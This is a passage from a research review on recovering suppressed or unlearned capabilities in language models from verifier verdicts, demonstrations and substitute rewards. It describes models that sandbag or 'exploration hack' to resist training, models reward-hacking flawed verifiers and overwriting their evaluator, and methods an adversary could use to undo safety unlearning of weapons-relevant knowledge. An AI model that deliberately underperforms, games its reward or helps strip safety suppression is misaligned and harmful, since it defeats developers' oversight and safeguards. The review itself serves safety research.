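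Verifier errors can do little harm when they affect a whole group together. If a verifier reverses every verdict in a group, every advantage keeps its size but changes sign. With 20% of groups reversed, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. Plesner and colleagues tested this rate on programming problems, and the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the run without noise. Flipping individual verdicts did more harm, because it changes which answers look best within a group. At a 10% rate, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 with individual flips and to 0.891 with group flips.

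However, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a later pass could correct an earlier one. Real errors often persist across passes. Gupta and Joshi report a study that replaced right answers in the key with the model's own wrong ones. Performance fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was, and the loss grew steadily in between. They argue that the field's apparent contradictions mostly come from comparing different kinds of error, and the evidence supports them.

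The worst errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect verifier, their models improved from about 20% of answers right to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but had little effect on the final score. The researchers then made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word.

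When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but they stopped improving well short of the usual score. When it was "python", they learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcome depended on how often the rewarded behaviour appeared at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers.

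A verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict how well training would work. When one verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the true sum, training stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved that range by accepting errors in only one direction. This lowered the initial false positive rate but led to worse results, apparently because the models learned to aim consistently too high or too low.

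False negatives were much easier to overcome. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all the right ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. They learned even though J started close to zero, whereas verifiers with a much higher initial J ruined training. Rad and colleagues' equation allows error rates to change over time, but it treats all wrong answers alike, so it cannot represent a model that learns which wrong answers pass.

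Language-model judges have such weaknesses even when nobody plants them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Plesner and colleagues replaced their program tests with a small judge model. The trained model's score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's ratings kept rising. With a larger judge, the score reached 0.871.

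Models don't always learn to exploit a verifier's flaws. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment whose tests let some wrong programs through. Training inflated the scores on those tests, but the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, and performance on other problems did not suffer. The models apparently never found a pattern that reliably fooled the tests.

A model is more likely to learn to exploit the verifier when the skill being trained is suppressed. Most of the models in these experiments gave right answers fairly often from the start, at rates of about 13% for Rad and colleagues, 20% for Egashira and colleagues, and 49% for Plesner and colleagues on programming. But if right answers appear once in 10,000 tries and some behaviour that fools the verifier appears once in 20, the exploit appears in training 500 times as often as the skill. Gupta and Joshi describe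 a similar tendency in an experiment where models could overwrite their own evaluator. The models were most likely to succeed at this when honest rewards were scarce.

An adversary can limit the damage from a flawed verifier by mixing in verdicts from a more accurate source. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on some training steps and the flawed one on the rest. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent stalling, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on one step in two. With 256 verdicts per step and 500 steps, that is about 12,800 accurate verdicts to prevent stalling and 64,000 to prevent the collapse.

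## Experiments that recover hidden capabilities from verdicts

Most of the models in the experiments on verifier errors had no suppressed skill, so those results provide little evidence about undoing suppression. To test recovery, researchers need a model with a hidden skill whose full strength they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models and reported how many verdicts they used to recover the skills.

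### Locking a skill behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues used two models for each lock, training the stronger one to imitate the weaker one whenever the password was missing from the prompt. For programming, the stronger model was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and the weaker one was Pythia-1B, with 1 billion. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most prompts that called for weak answers contained a decoy, such as a chess opening or "Swordfish are the best fish", presumably so that only the real password would work.

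The locked model's score with the password shows how much skill there is to recover. The recovery attempts themselves never used the password.

The main experiments covered four skills: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the bug in a program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues used separate problems for locking, recovery and the final test, so a high final score means the skill came back on new problems.

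### Around 30,000 verdicts

Expert iteration ran for 50 rounds of 640 verdicts each, or 32,000 in total. The experiments also tested iterated DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of answers. In each round, the model writes two answers to each of 1,100 problems and the verifier judges both. If one passes and the other fails, training makes the passing answer more likely relative to the failing one. Twelve rounds took 26,400 verdicts.

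Both methods restored most of the skill at writing programs and explaining bugs if the locked model was imitating a good enough weak model. The totals are the amounts the researchers chose to use, so they are upper limits on what recovery required in those runs.

Recovery worked less well in mathematics because Pythia-1B is very bad at it, so a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely produced a right answer for training to reinforce. When the researchers locked a model to output random tokens, reinforcement learning could not find good answers to reinforce.

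The starting odds α matter so much because when a round produces fewer than 64 right answers, expert iteration fills the rest of its 64 training places with random wrong ones. With an α of 2%, a round yields about 13 right answers, so a fifth of the training examples are right. If training on them brings the model to 20%, the next round yields about 128, twice as many as needed. With an α of 0.1%, more than half of all rounds contain no right answer. The same problem affects training on pairs. At 2%, about 43 of the 1,100 pairs contain one pass and one failure, and at 0.1% only about two do.

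A few mediocre demonstrations can get training past this point. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained some locked models on a small number of answers from Pythia-7B, which is better than Pythia-1B but far from expert, and then trained them on verdicts. The models often reached high scores in fewer steps than with verdicts alone.

Graded scores helped less. The researchers replaced pass-or-fail verdicts with similarity to a reference explanation for bug explanations, and with another model's quality rating for programs. Training sped up a little, but the results did not change overall. Performance on programs eventually declined because the highest-rated code was not always correct.

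Further training on the weak model's own answers, without any verdicts, also raised accuracy slightly on two of the four tasks, perhaps because almost any training partly undoes the suppression. Greenblatt and colleagues judge this effect too small to explain their main results.

### What one demonstration can do

A single demonstration often did about as much as those tens of thousands of verdicts. On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four, but MMLU, whose answers are single letters, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise.

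Counting bits supports this explanation. The correct answer to a four-choice question carries at most 2 bits, so 300 MMLU answers carry at most 600 bits. A single 300-token program also carries 600 bits if its tokens average 2 bits each. At an α of 2%, a verdict carries only about 0.14 bits.

Demonstrations have to be good, though. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own full skill, however many examples they saw. On bug explanations, even the reference answers left the models far short of full skill. The gap closed when the demonstrations came from the stronger model before it was locked, which an adversary would not have.

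*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for recovering hidden capabilities from models that had been password-locked in a new way. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, putting worked examples in the prompt worked reasonably well, and directly steering the model's internal activity was ineffective.

### Recovery that spreads to other subjects

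If one mechanism hides many answers, unlocking some of them should unlock the rest. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by giving locked models 512 demonstrations from only one part of a subject. In mathematics, demonstrations from one group of topics or one difficulty level completely restored performance on the others. On MMLU, results varied by subject but were usually close to those from demonstrations covering every subject. They also locked one model on both programming and mathematics, and demonstrations from either helped with both.

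This worked even when each subject had its own password. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that answering correctly in general is a more prominent pattern in the model than answering correctly in a single subject, such as biology. If so, an adversary might be able to use a verifier for harmless problems to recover a dangerous skill they have no verifier for.

That conclusion is tentative because these tests used demonstrations, and training on verdicts might not transfer as well. A single training process also imposed all the locks at once. A developer who suppressed chemistry and programming by different methods at different times might leave much less in common between the two locks. The locks with separate passwords also worked less well, with models performing better than intended without the password and worse than intended with it.

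The lock spread in much the same way. When the researchers left one subject out of the locking, the model still underperformed on it, and demonstrations from that subject restored the skill no more efficiently than demonstrations from the locked subjects.

How hard a model is to unlock also depends on when it was locked. In a toy task, small networks had to apply a chain of simple functions to a row of digits. Networks locked throughout their training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as networks that learned the skill first and the lock afterward, but the number was still small.

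### Locks that hold against verdicts

Password-locked models fail by imitating a weaker model, whose attempts sometimes succeed. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang and colleagues instead trained models to follow a strategy for failing. Exploration hacking is when a model deliberately controls what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence what it learns.

One set of experiments used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions about biology relevant to weapons. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-14B to choose a wrong answer and another to choose the shortest option. They then trained both models with an ordinary group-based method that rewarded right answers. The wrong-answer model's accuracy rose from 25%, which is chance level, to more than 50%. The shortest-answer model's accuracy stayed flat, even though that model had followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared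 with 95% for the wrong-answer model.

Larger groups of tries sped up recovery overall but usually did not break the shortest-answer lock. With groups of eight, the lock broke in one run, after about 500 training steps.

Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the model's tries vary. Two models can both score 25% and use the same number of verdicts, yet differ in how much training can learn from those verdicts. A model that picks a letter at random each time gets both passes and fails in 68% of its groups of four, and group-based training requires that mix. Another model always picks the shortest option, which happens to be right on a quarter of the questions. Its four tries at any question all get the same verdict, so none of its groups contains anything to learn from.

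The actual shortest-answer model departed from its rule in a fifth of cases, so its groups were not all uniform. But the rule also earned rewards. If the shortest option is right a quarter of the time, following the rule is rewarded a quarter of the time, and so is choosing at random among the other three options. Averaged over many questions, the verdicts don't reward departures more than the rule unless the departures draw on what the model knows about biology. The wrong-answer model departs from its strategy whenever it answers correctly, so every reward trains it away from that strategy.

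The models' written reasoning suggests another explanation. In one example, the wrong-answer model first works out which option is probably right and then picks a different one. It still uses its knowledge, so training only has to change the last step. A model that instead compares the lengths of the options may never work out the answer.

### Stronger locks and a misplaced reward

Jang and colleagues also built models that fail only in certain contexts, which makes it easier to confirm that the models still have the skill. One such model normally passed about 65% of tests on programming problems, but only about 20% when the code loaded a package that researchers use for safety evaluations.

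This lock was stronger when the researchers trained it for longer. Reinforcement learning raised the hidden performance to two or three times its starting level after 40 steps of locking, but did not raise it after 180 steps. The model kept its normal performance in other contexts throughout.

Capabilities suppressed only by instructions were much easier to recover. On a task of writing fast code for graphics processors, a model told to underperform returned to its normal level within 100 steps of training, while a version trained to underperform stayed below that level for more than 500 steps.

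In another experiment, the model had a search tool and deliberately failed when the prompt contained a tag. It did this by searching for vague phrases such as "biology studies" instead of the virus in the question. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and, to a lesser extent, use of the tool. The model's accuracy improved on prompts without the tag, but on prompts with the tag it learned to search more often while its accuracy fell.

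The reward for using the tool may have contributed to this failure, because a model can earn it by running more searches, even ones that don't help answer the question. Other partial-credit schemes have the same weakness. But more detailed rewards can also help. Jang and colleagues found that training was harder to resist on programming tasks with several tests per problem than on multiple-choice questions, because different attempts pass different tests, so training can compare their scores.

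### What starting odds leave out

If the shortest-answer model followed its rule perfectly, its α would be 1 on a quarter of the questions and 0 on the rest. A calculation from the average of 25% would wrongly predict an easy recovery. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theory handles this case correctly because their Likelihood Quantile depends on the hard prompts and would be zero.

The theory fits less well when a lock is imperfect. Two models can have the same odds of success on every prompt and still respond differently to training, because one fails at random and the other fails by following a rule that is sometimes rewarded. The odds can also fall during training, as they did for the model with the search tool. A model that recognises when it is in training can, in principle, keep its odds low.

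Verdicts may still be useful even when a training run fails. On a four-option question, anyone with a perfect verifier can find the right letter in at most three verdicts, and in 2.25 on average, regardless of what the model does. The right letters can then serve as demonstrations. If 300 of them were enough, as they roughly were for the password-locked model on MMLU, collecting them would take about 675 verdicts. It is uncertain whether single letters would break the shortest-answer lock, and this method does not work for long answers.

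Demonstrations did break the locks that verdicts had not broken. Jang and colleagues trained the search-tool model on 2,560 examples of good behaviour, half of them with the tag. After ten training steps, its accuracy with the tag had risen from 80% to 98%. The 80% starting score shows that this lock hid only part of the skill, so the fast recovery is less impressive than it looks.

In the more informative programming experiment, the demonstrations came from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and the researchers kept only its high-scoring answers. Training on them restored the larger model's hidden performance to its normal level in about 80 steps for the weak lock and 100 for the strong one. The verifier was useful here for selecting another model's answers. An adversary can do the same if some other model sometimes succeeds at the task, even if that model is worse than the locked one.

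Researchers created all of these locks by training the models to resist. Jang and colleagues also used only one family of models and one reinforcement learning method, and they say that longer training or other methods might recover more. Their results show that a lock can defeat a standard training run, but they don't establish a minimum number of verdicts for recovery.

### Verdicts against unlearning

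Locked models are convenient to study, but developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge are more likely to use unlearning. One unlearning method, LUNAR, changes a single part of the network so that questions about the forgotten material produce the kind of internal activity that normally leads the model to answer "I don't know".

A small 2026 test applied group-based training to a Llama-2-7B model that LUNAR had edited to unlearn facts about invented legal contracts. The model initially gave about 5% of the answers in one try and about 30% in 16 tries. After five passes of training, it gave 60% in one try. Most of the changes were in earlier parts of the network than the one LUNAR had edited, which suggests that training bypassed the edit and left it in place.

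The starting figures also show that some facts were much easier to recover than others. If every fact had an α of 5%, 16 tries would have revealed 56% of the facts, but they revealed only 30%.

This result is evidence that reinforcement learning can reverse unlearning, but it is weaker evidence of what an outside attacker could gain. The verifier scored each answer by its overlap with a reference text, so whoever ran it already had the answers. A stronger test would train on some of the facts and measure recovery of the others. The reported result does not show how much recovery would carry over to facts left out of training. The facts were also invented and narrow, so the results might differ for knowledge spread across many sources.

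*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) makes a model unlearn a named algorithm and then tests whether the model can work it out again with different amounts of help. This target would suit a better test of recovery from verdicts, because someone can check a rediscovered algorithm by running it, without a reference text. Verdicts can also suppress a skill. In the unlearning phase, another model judges whether each answer reveals the algorithm and whether the answer remains readable.

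### The size of the change in bits

If one demonstration can undo a lock, it may change the model very little. Several papers have tried to measure how small such a change can be.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares the size of the update with the information available from verdicts. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which produced about 320,000 verdicts, each carrying at most one bit. The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained only an adapter, a small set of numbers added to the model. Even the smallest adapter, which had about 3 million numbers and could store far more than 320,000 bits, matched the results of training the whole model.

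In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, which a fixed scheme turned into changes throughout Qwen2.5-7B. At 16 bits per number, the whole update takes up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. It raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, the score reached 95%.

Training on demonstrations did worse at this size, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues argue that a demonstration mixes what matters with incidental details such as wording, and that training pushes the model to reproduce both, while rewards pick out only what affects success. But in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, one demonstration could replace thousands of verdicts. The two results are compatible if learning incidental details does little harm when training can adjust many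 numbers, but leaves too little capacity for the useful part when it can adjust only 13.

### Why 208 bits took 90,000 verdicts

Morris and colleagues used 90,000 verdicts to train a 208-bit update, so their result doesn't show that about 208 verdicts are enough to find one. They trained on 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem and three passes through the set. They also tried seven learning rates at each update size and averaged over three runs. If every run was the same length, finding the best result for one size took about 1.9 million verdicts.

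The update takes 208 bits (26 bytes) to store once someone has found it, but finding it can take far more than 208 verdicts, as with the hidden six-digit code. Using it also requires the original model and the scheme that turns its 13 numbers into changes to the model's weights.

Each verdict also applies to only one answer, while the adversary is searching for an update. If two candidate updates give accuracies of 76% and 77%, knowing which is better is a single bit of information. But telling them apart reliably from independent samples takes about 14,000 verdicts on each, because chance variation in the answers can easily hide a difference of one percentage point. Group-based training doesn't compare whole updates this way, but it has to average out the same kind of noise.

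Most of the information in the verdicts never reaches the update. A verdict carries about 0.8 bits at 76% accuracy and about 0.44 bits at 91%. The 90,000 verdicts therefore carried roughly 40,000 to 70,000 bits, but the update could hold at most 208 bits. Much of the rest concerned which problems were hard and which answers happened to be right.

The size of an update is not a firm minimum on the number of bits needed either. If many settings of the 13 numbers work equally well, picking out one of them takes fewer than 208 bits.

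The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a pass-or-fail task can supply less than one bit per million tokens generated, and cautions that such figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning works as well as it does with so little information. It looks for part of the answer in how much of the training signal is noise, which is consistent with the gap between 208 bits and 90,000 verdicts.

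### Skills that were never suppressed

Nobody had suppressed these models' mathematical ability. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76% of the word problems before training, so rewards were frequent from the first step. If it had solved one problem in a thousand and not improved, 90,000 verdicts would have included about 90 successes.

Even the 15-point gain may overstate how much the model learned. In another comparison in the same paper, training 13 numbers raises the model's GSM8K score from 88.2% to 91.8%. The low starting score in the first comparison may partly reflect how the model was prompted or how it presented its answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, perhaps by encouraging longer answers. Llama models responded less, and barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers.

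That explanation makes the result more relevant to suppression, since a lock may also be a small change in how a model uses knowledge it already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap it measured. But a small update can still be hard to find. Undoing the shortest-answer lock might take only a tiny change, yet verdicts usually weren't enough to find one.

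The number of training problems can also be misleading, because the model can attempt the same problem many times and each attempt needs its own verdict. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which reinforcement learning improved reasoning with a single training example. Training on one example would reduce the number of problems an adversary needs to be able to check, but not necessarily the number of checks.

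### Eliciting and teaching

A small update does not by itself show whether training brought out an existing skill or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure intended to help distinguish the two. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits it would take to specify the right answer given the model's predictions. A confident correct prediction takes few bits and a poor one takes many. They then subtract the average number of bits that the fully trained model needs on new examples. The total over all n training examples is the excess description length (EDL):

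EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits for example i before training on it, and L is the final average on new examples.

Suppose a model starts by guessing on four-option questions, which takes 2 bits per answer, and ends up needing 0.2. If it reaches that level after ten examples, its EDL is 18 bits. If it improves only after 1,000 examples, its EDL is 1,800 bits, even though its starting and final scores are the same. A low EDL suggests that the model already had the skill. If the labels are random, the model learns nothing that carries over to new examples, and the expected EDL is zero.

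*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It finds that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. In many cases, a few bits in a single example recovered much of the model's best performance. This agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues found for password-locked models.

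Donoway and colleagues also argue that one yes-or-no label can remove many bits of uncertainty if it eliminates all but one of many possible rules. This rarely happens, because if only one of 1,000 equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" identifies the rule but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. Like a verdict when success is unlikely, the label therefore supplies far less than one bit on average.

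Their formal statement is subject to this limit too. It assumes that only one rule fits the observed label and that the rules are divided equally among the possible labels. Both assumptions can hold only if there are as many rules as labels, so a yes-or-no label distinguishes just two rules and provides one bit. A long demonstration can provide much more information because each of its many tokens can rule out some possibilities.

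EDL also applies to right answers, not verdicts. It can indicate that a few demonstrations would bring out a skill, but it does not measure how many tries the model needs before a verifier accepts an answer. A locked model could have a very low EDL and still give no right answers during reinforcement learning.

The table lists the main measurements. Its rows are not directly comparable because the tasks differ and some experiments measured training in steps or passes.

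| Experiment | Feedback | Starting performance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues, programs and bug explanations | 32,000 verdicts (expert iteration) or 26,400 (iterated DPO) | Similar to a weak model | Most of the skill, if the weak model was good enough |
| Greenblatt and colleagues, mathematics | Same budgets | Very low | Weaker recovery |
| Greenblatt and colleagues, long answers | Often one demonstration | Similar to a weak model | Most of the skill |
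| Greenblatt and colleagues, MMLU | A few hundred demonstrations | Similar to a weak model | Most of the skill |
| Jang and colleagues, wrong-answer lock | Verdicts in groups of four | 25% | Over 50% |
| Jang and colleagues, shortest-answer lock | Verdicts in groups of four or eight | About 25% | Usually flat, with one late break |
| Jang and colleagues, search-tool lock | A set of 2,560 demonstrations, ten steps | 80% | 98% |
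| Facts unlearned with LUNAR | Overlap scores, five passes | 5% | 60% |
| Morris and colleagues, mathematics that nobody had suppressed | 90,000 verdicts | 76% | 91% |

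## Training without an outside verifier

In the experiments so far, somebody supplied the verdicts, even if some were wrong. Withholding verifiers, for example by keeping answer keys private, won't block recovery if the adversary can make a substitute. Researchers have trained ordinary models on four substitutes: the model's most common answer, its own confidence or consistency, another model's judgement, and rewards unrelated to the answer. All four have raised scores, but a suppressed model is a harder case because its own answers are misleading.

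### The majority answer

When a model answers a question many times, its right answers agree while its wrong ones often differ, so the most common answer is a reasonable guess at the right one. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) based a reward on that guess, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, the program treats the most common final answer as correct, and group-based training rewards the attempts that match it.

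The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The model trained on the same problems, but without their answers. Training on one set of problems also improved scores on others, so the model did more than settle on an answer to each training question. But the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions, and another model, Mistral-Nemo, fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

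At the start of training on AIME, the vote picked the right answer to 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the voted answer and so correctly received no reward.

The 92% reward accuracy doesn't show that the rewards favor right answers on every problem. Suppose 17% of the tries at a problem give the voted answer, which is wrong, and 5% give the right answer. The other 78% are wrong and get no reward, so 78% of the rewards are correct. But only wrong tries are rewarded, so J is negative and training makes the right answer rarer. The gains presumably come from problems where the vote is right and spread from there to other problems.

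*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in majority votes on questions with two possible answers. The first is chance, which can make a small sample favour the model's less common answer. This error shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The second is that the model's more common answer may be wrong, in which case a larger sample makes the vote more likely to be wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time, the majority of five samples is right about 32% of the time, and the majority of 65 samples only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that there is generally no way to detect this second error without outside supervision, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

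### Voting on a suppressed model

Suppose a suppressed model refuses a question in 60% of tries, gives the same weak, wrong answer in 25%, and gives the right answer in 15%. An adversary with a perfect verifier would find a right answer in about seven tries on average. The table shows which response a vote would reward instead.

| What the adversary counts | Shares | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply | Refusal 60%, weak answer 25%, right answer 15% | Refusal |
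| Only replies that are not refusals | Weak answer 62.5%, right answer 37.5% | Weak answer |
| The same, if the weak answers are split evenly among five different errors | Right answer 37.5%, each error 12.5% | Right answer |

If the adversary counts every reply in the vote, training rewards refusals and strengthens the suppression. The adversary can easily recognise and discard refusals, but then the weak answer usually wins. With 64 tries, the right answer wins only about 8% of the time, and with 256 tries, less than 1%. Voting recovers the skill only in the last row, where the wrong answers differ from one another.

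Whether majority voting can recover a suppressed skill depends heavily on how the developer suppressed it. Refusal training may leave the right answer as the most common one among the replies that aren't refusals, and a vote could then reinforce it. A model trained to imitate a weaker one repeats the weaker model's common errors, so a vote could reinforce those instead. The shortest-answer lock that Jang and colleagues built is even worse for the adversary, since nearly every vote would go to the shortest option.

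Better ways of counting answers help a little. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) treats the tries as a network of answers that support each other to different degrees, which can sometimes identify the right answer even when a wrong one is more common. Across 42 combinations of model and test, this method gained 21.7 percentage points on average, against 20.4 for plain voting. Voting also needs short answers that can match exactly. Two correct programs or laboratory procedures will rarely be identical, so an adversary would need some other way to decide which ones agree.

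### Confidence and coherence

A model's confidence can serve as a reward without any vote. One common version trains the model to lower its entropy, the measure of unpredictability used earlier for verdicts. The 60/25/15 split has an entropy of about 1.35 bits, which falls to zero if the model always gives the same reply, whichever reply that is. The refusal is the easiest one to reach. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that lowering entropy was not enough by itself to improve even ordinary models, although other papers have reported gains from it.

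Coherence across many questions is a more promising signal. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask a model to label a set of claims as true or false in whatever way makes the labels fit together best. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, scores a set of labels like this:

score = w × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

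The weight w balances the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, as it can when all the labels follow one concept it knows. The second part penalises contradictory labels, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as true. Without this penalty, labelling everything "true" would score well.

The search starts by assigning random labels to about eight claims. At each step, the program picks a claim, gives it the label that is most likely under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

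Llama 3 models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the true ones, both at checking solutions to school mathematics problems and at spotting common misconceptions. Without this training, the models often did no better than guessing when asked directly. The method was 80% accurate at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues also labelled 5,000 pairs of replies this way, trained a judge on them, and used the judge to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant matched one trained with human labels, though it did worse on mathematics and programming.

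An adversary could use the same steps to build a verifier from the suppressed model's own knowledge. This might work if suppression stops a model from producing right answers but not from recognising them. That is plausible because Gekhman and colleagues' classifier picked out right answers that their models never gave, though they trained the classifier on labelled examples.

The method finds whichever concept is most prominent in the model, which may not be correctness. Wen and colleagues showed this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. Nothing pointed the model to that rule, and its labels were no better than chance.

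Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on harder data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They added a note to mathematics problems saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When they asked whether political statements were true, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning rather than by truth. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no right answer, as about mathematics.

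For a model locked by imitation, the most prominent concept could be "what the weaker model would answer". The labels would then be coherent but would train the model to stay locked. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no right answers to compare against. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the model's initial beliefs are close to the truth, but suppression may distort those beliefs.

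### Another model as judge

A judge model doesn't share the suppressed model's training, so it may not make the same errors. But if the judge can and will answer questions on the dangerous subject, the adversary can get the answers from it directly. The interesting case is a judge that lacks the knowledge to answer but may still recognise correct answers.

How a model can be trained without an outside verifier depends on how much easier checking is than solving. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) choose the reward according to this gap. A model invents problems on a given topic and then tries to solve them. For arithmetic and algebra, where checking takes about as much work as solving, an answer is rewarded if it matches the model's most common answer to that problem. For programming, where checking is easier than solving, the model also writes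 five tests per problem, and the reward is the share its program passes.

Training with the vote raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. Rewarding only the format of the answers raised the linear-equation score to 55.3%, so much of that gain had little to do with the vote. The programming version of the model, trained with tests it had written itself, improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on competition problems. This result is more relevant to judges, but a computer ran every program, so the model had to say what the output should be, not work out what a given program would do.

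The case for using a judge that lacks the suppressed knowledge is strongest when answers can be checked directly, like the solution to an equation or a short derivation. On other tasks, such a judge can still reject refusals, contradictions and arithmetic errors. That feedback may be enough to recover the capability, because the suppressed model needs only a push towards a skill it already has. Mediocre demonstrations partly worked that way on Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models.

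The argument fails when correctness depends on facts about the world. A judge that knows no ceramics can check that the percentages in a glaze recipe add up to 100 and that the firing temperature is within a kiln's range. It can't tell whether the glaze will crack, however carefully it reads, because that takes prior knowledge or a test firing. Similarly, a judge that doesn't know an obscure number has nothing to check a recalled answer against.

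A mediocre judge can still work better than a vote. Suppose a judge for the 60/25/15 model rejects every refusal and accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of weak ones. In 100 tries, it accepts 12 right answers and 10 weak ones, for an average reward of 0.22. Right and weak answers both average more than that, so training at first makes both more common. As refusals disappear, the overall average rises above 0.4, the average for weak answers, and weak answers start to become less common. If the judge instead accepts 40% of right answers and 80% of weak ones, perhaps because the weak answers read more fluently, it accepts 6 right answers and 20 weak ones, and training settles on the weak answer.

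The adversary needs to know which of these judges they have, and testing for that requires some answers whose correctness they already know. Even a judge that is accurate enough at first may not remain so, since models can learn to produce answers that fool it.

### Random rewards

Training can raise a model's score even when the rewards are random and carry no information about which answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. They also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers. Random and wrong-answer rewards often did nothing for Llama and OLMo models.

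They attribute the gains to clipping, a rule that limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. If the limit is 20% of the current value, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards could therefore favour habits that are already common. For example, Qwen already reasoned by writing out code in 65% of its answers, and this rose to more than 90%.

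Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test, Qwen's rate was zero. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady gains but random ones did not. They also found that the usual chat format had lowered Qwen's starting score, so part of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the format.

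Memorisation can't fully explain the gains, though. Chen, Li and colleagues found gains in Llama models too, and calculated that clipping is too weak to act as a learning signal. They suggest that strong models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, then found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, using snapshots saved during the training of OLMo-2. Four of eight random-reward runs from one late snapshot rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. But the effect was erratic, and average changes across twelve late snapshots ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

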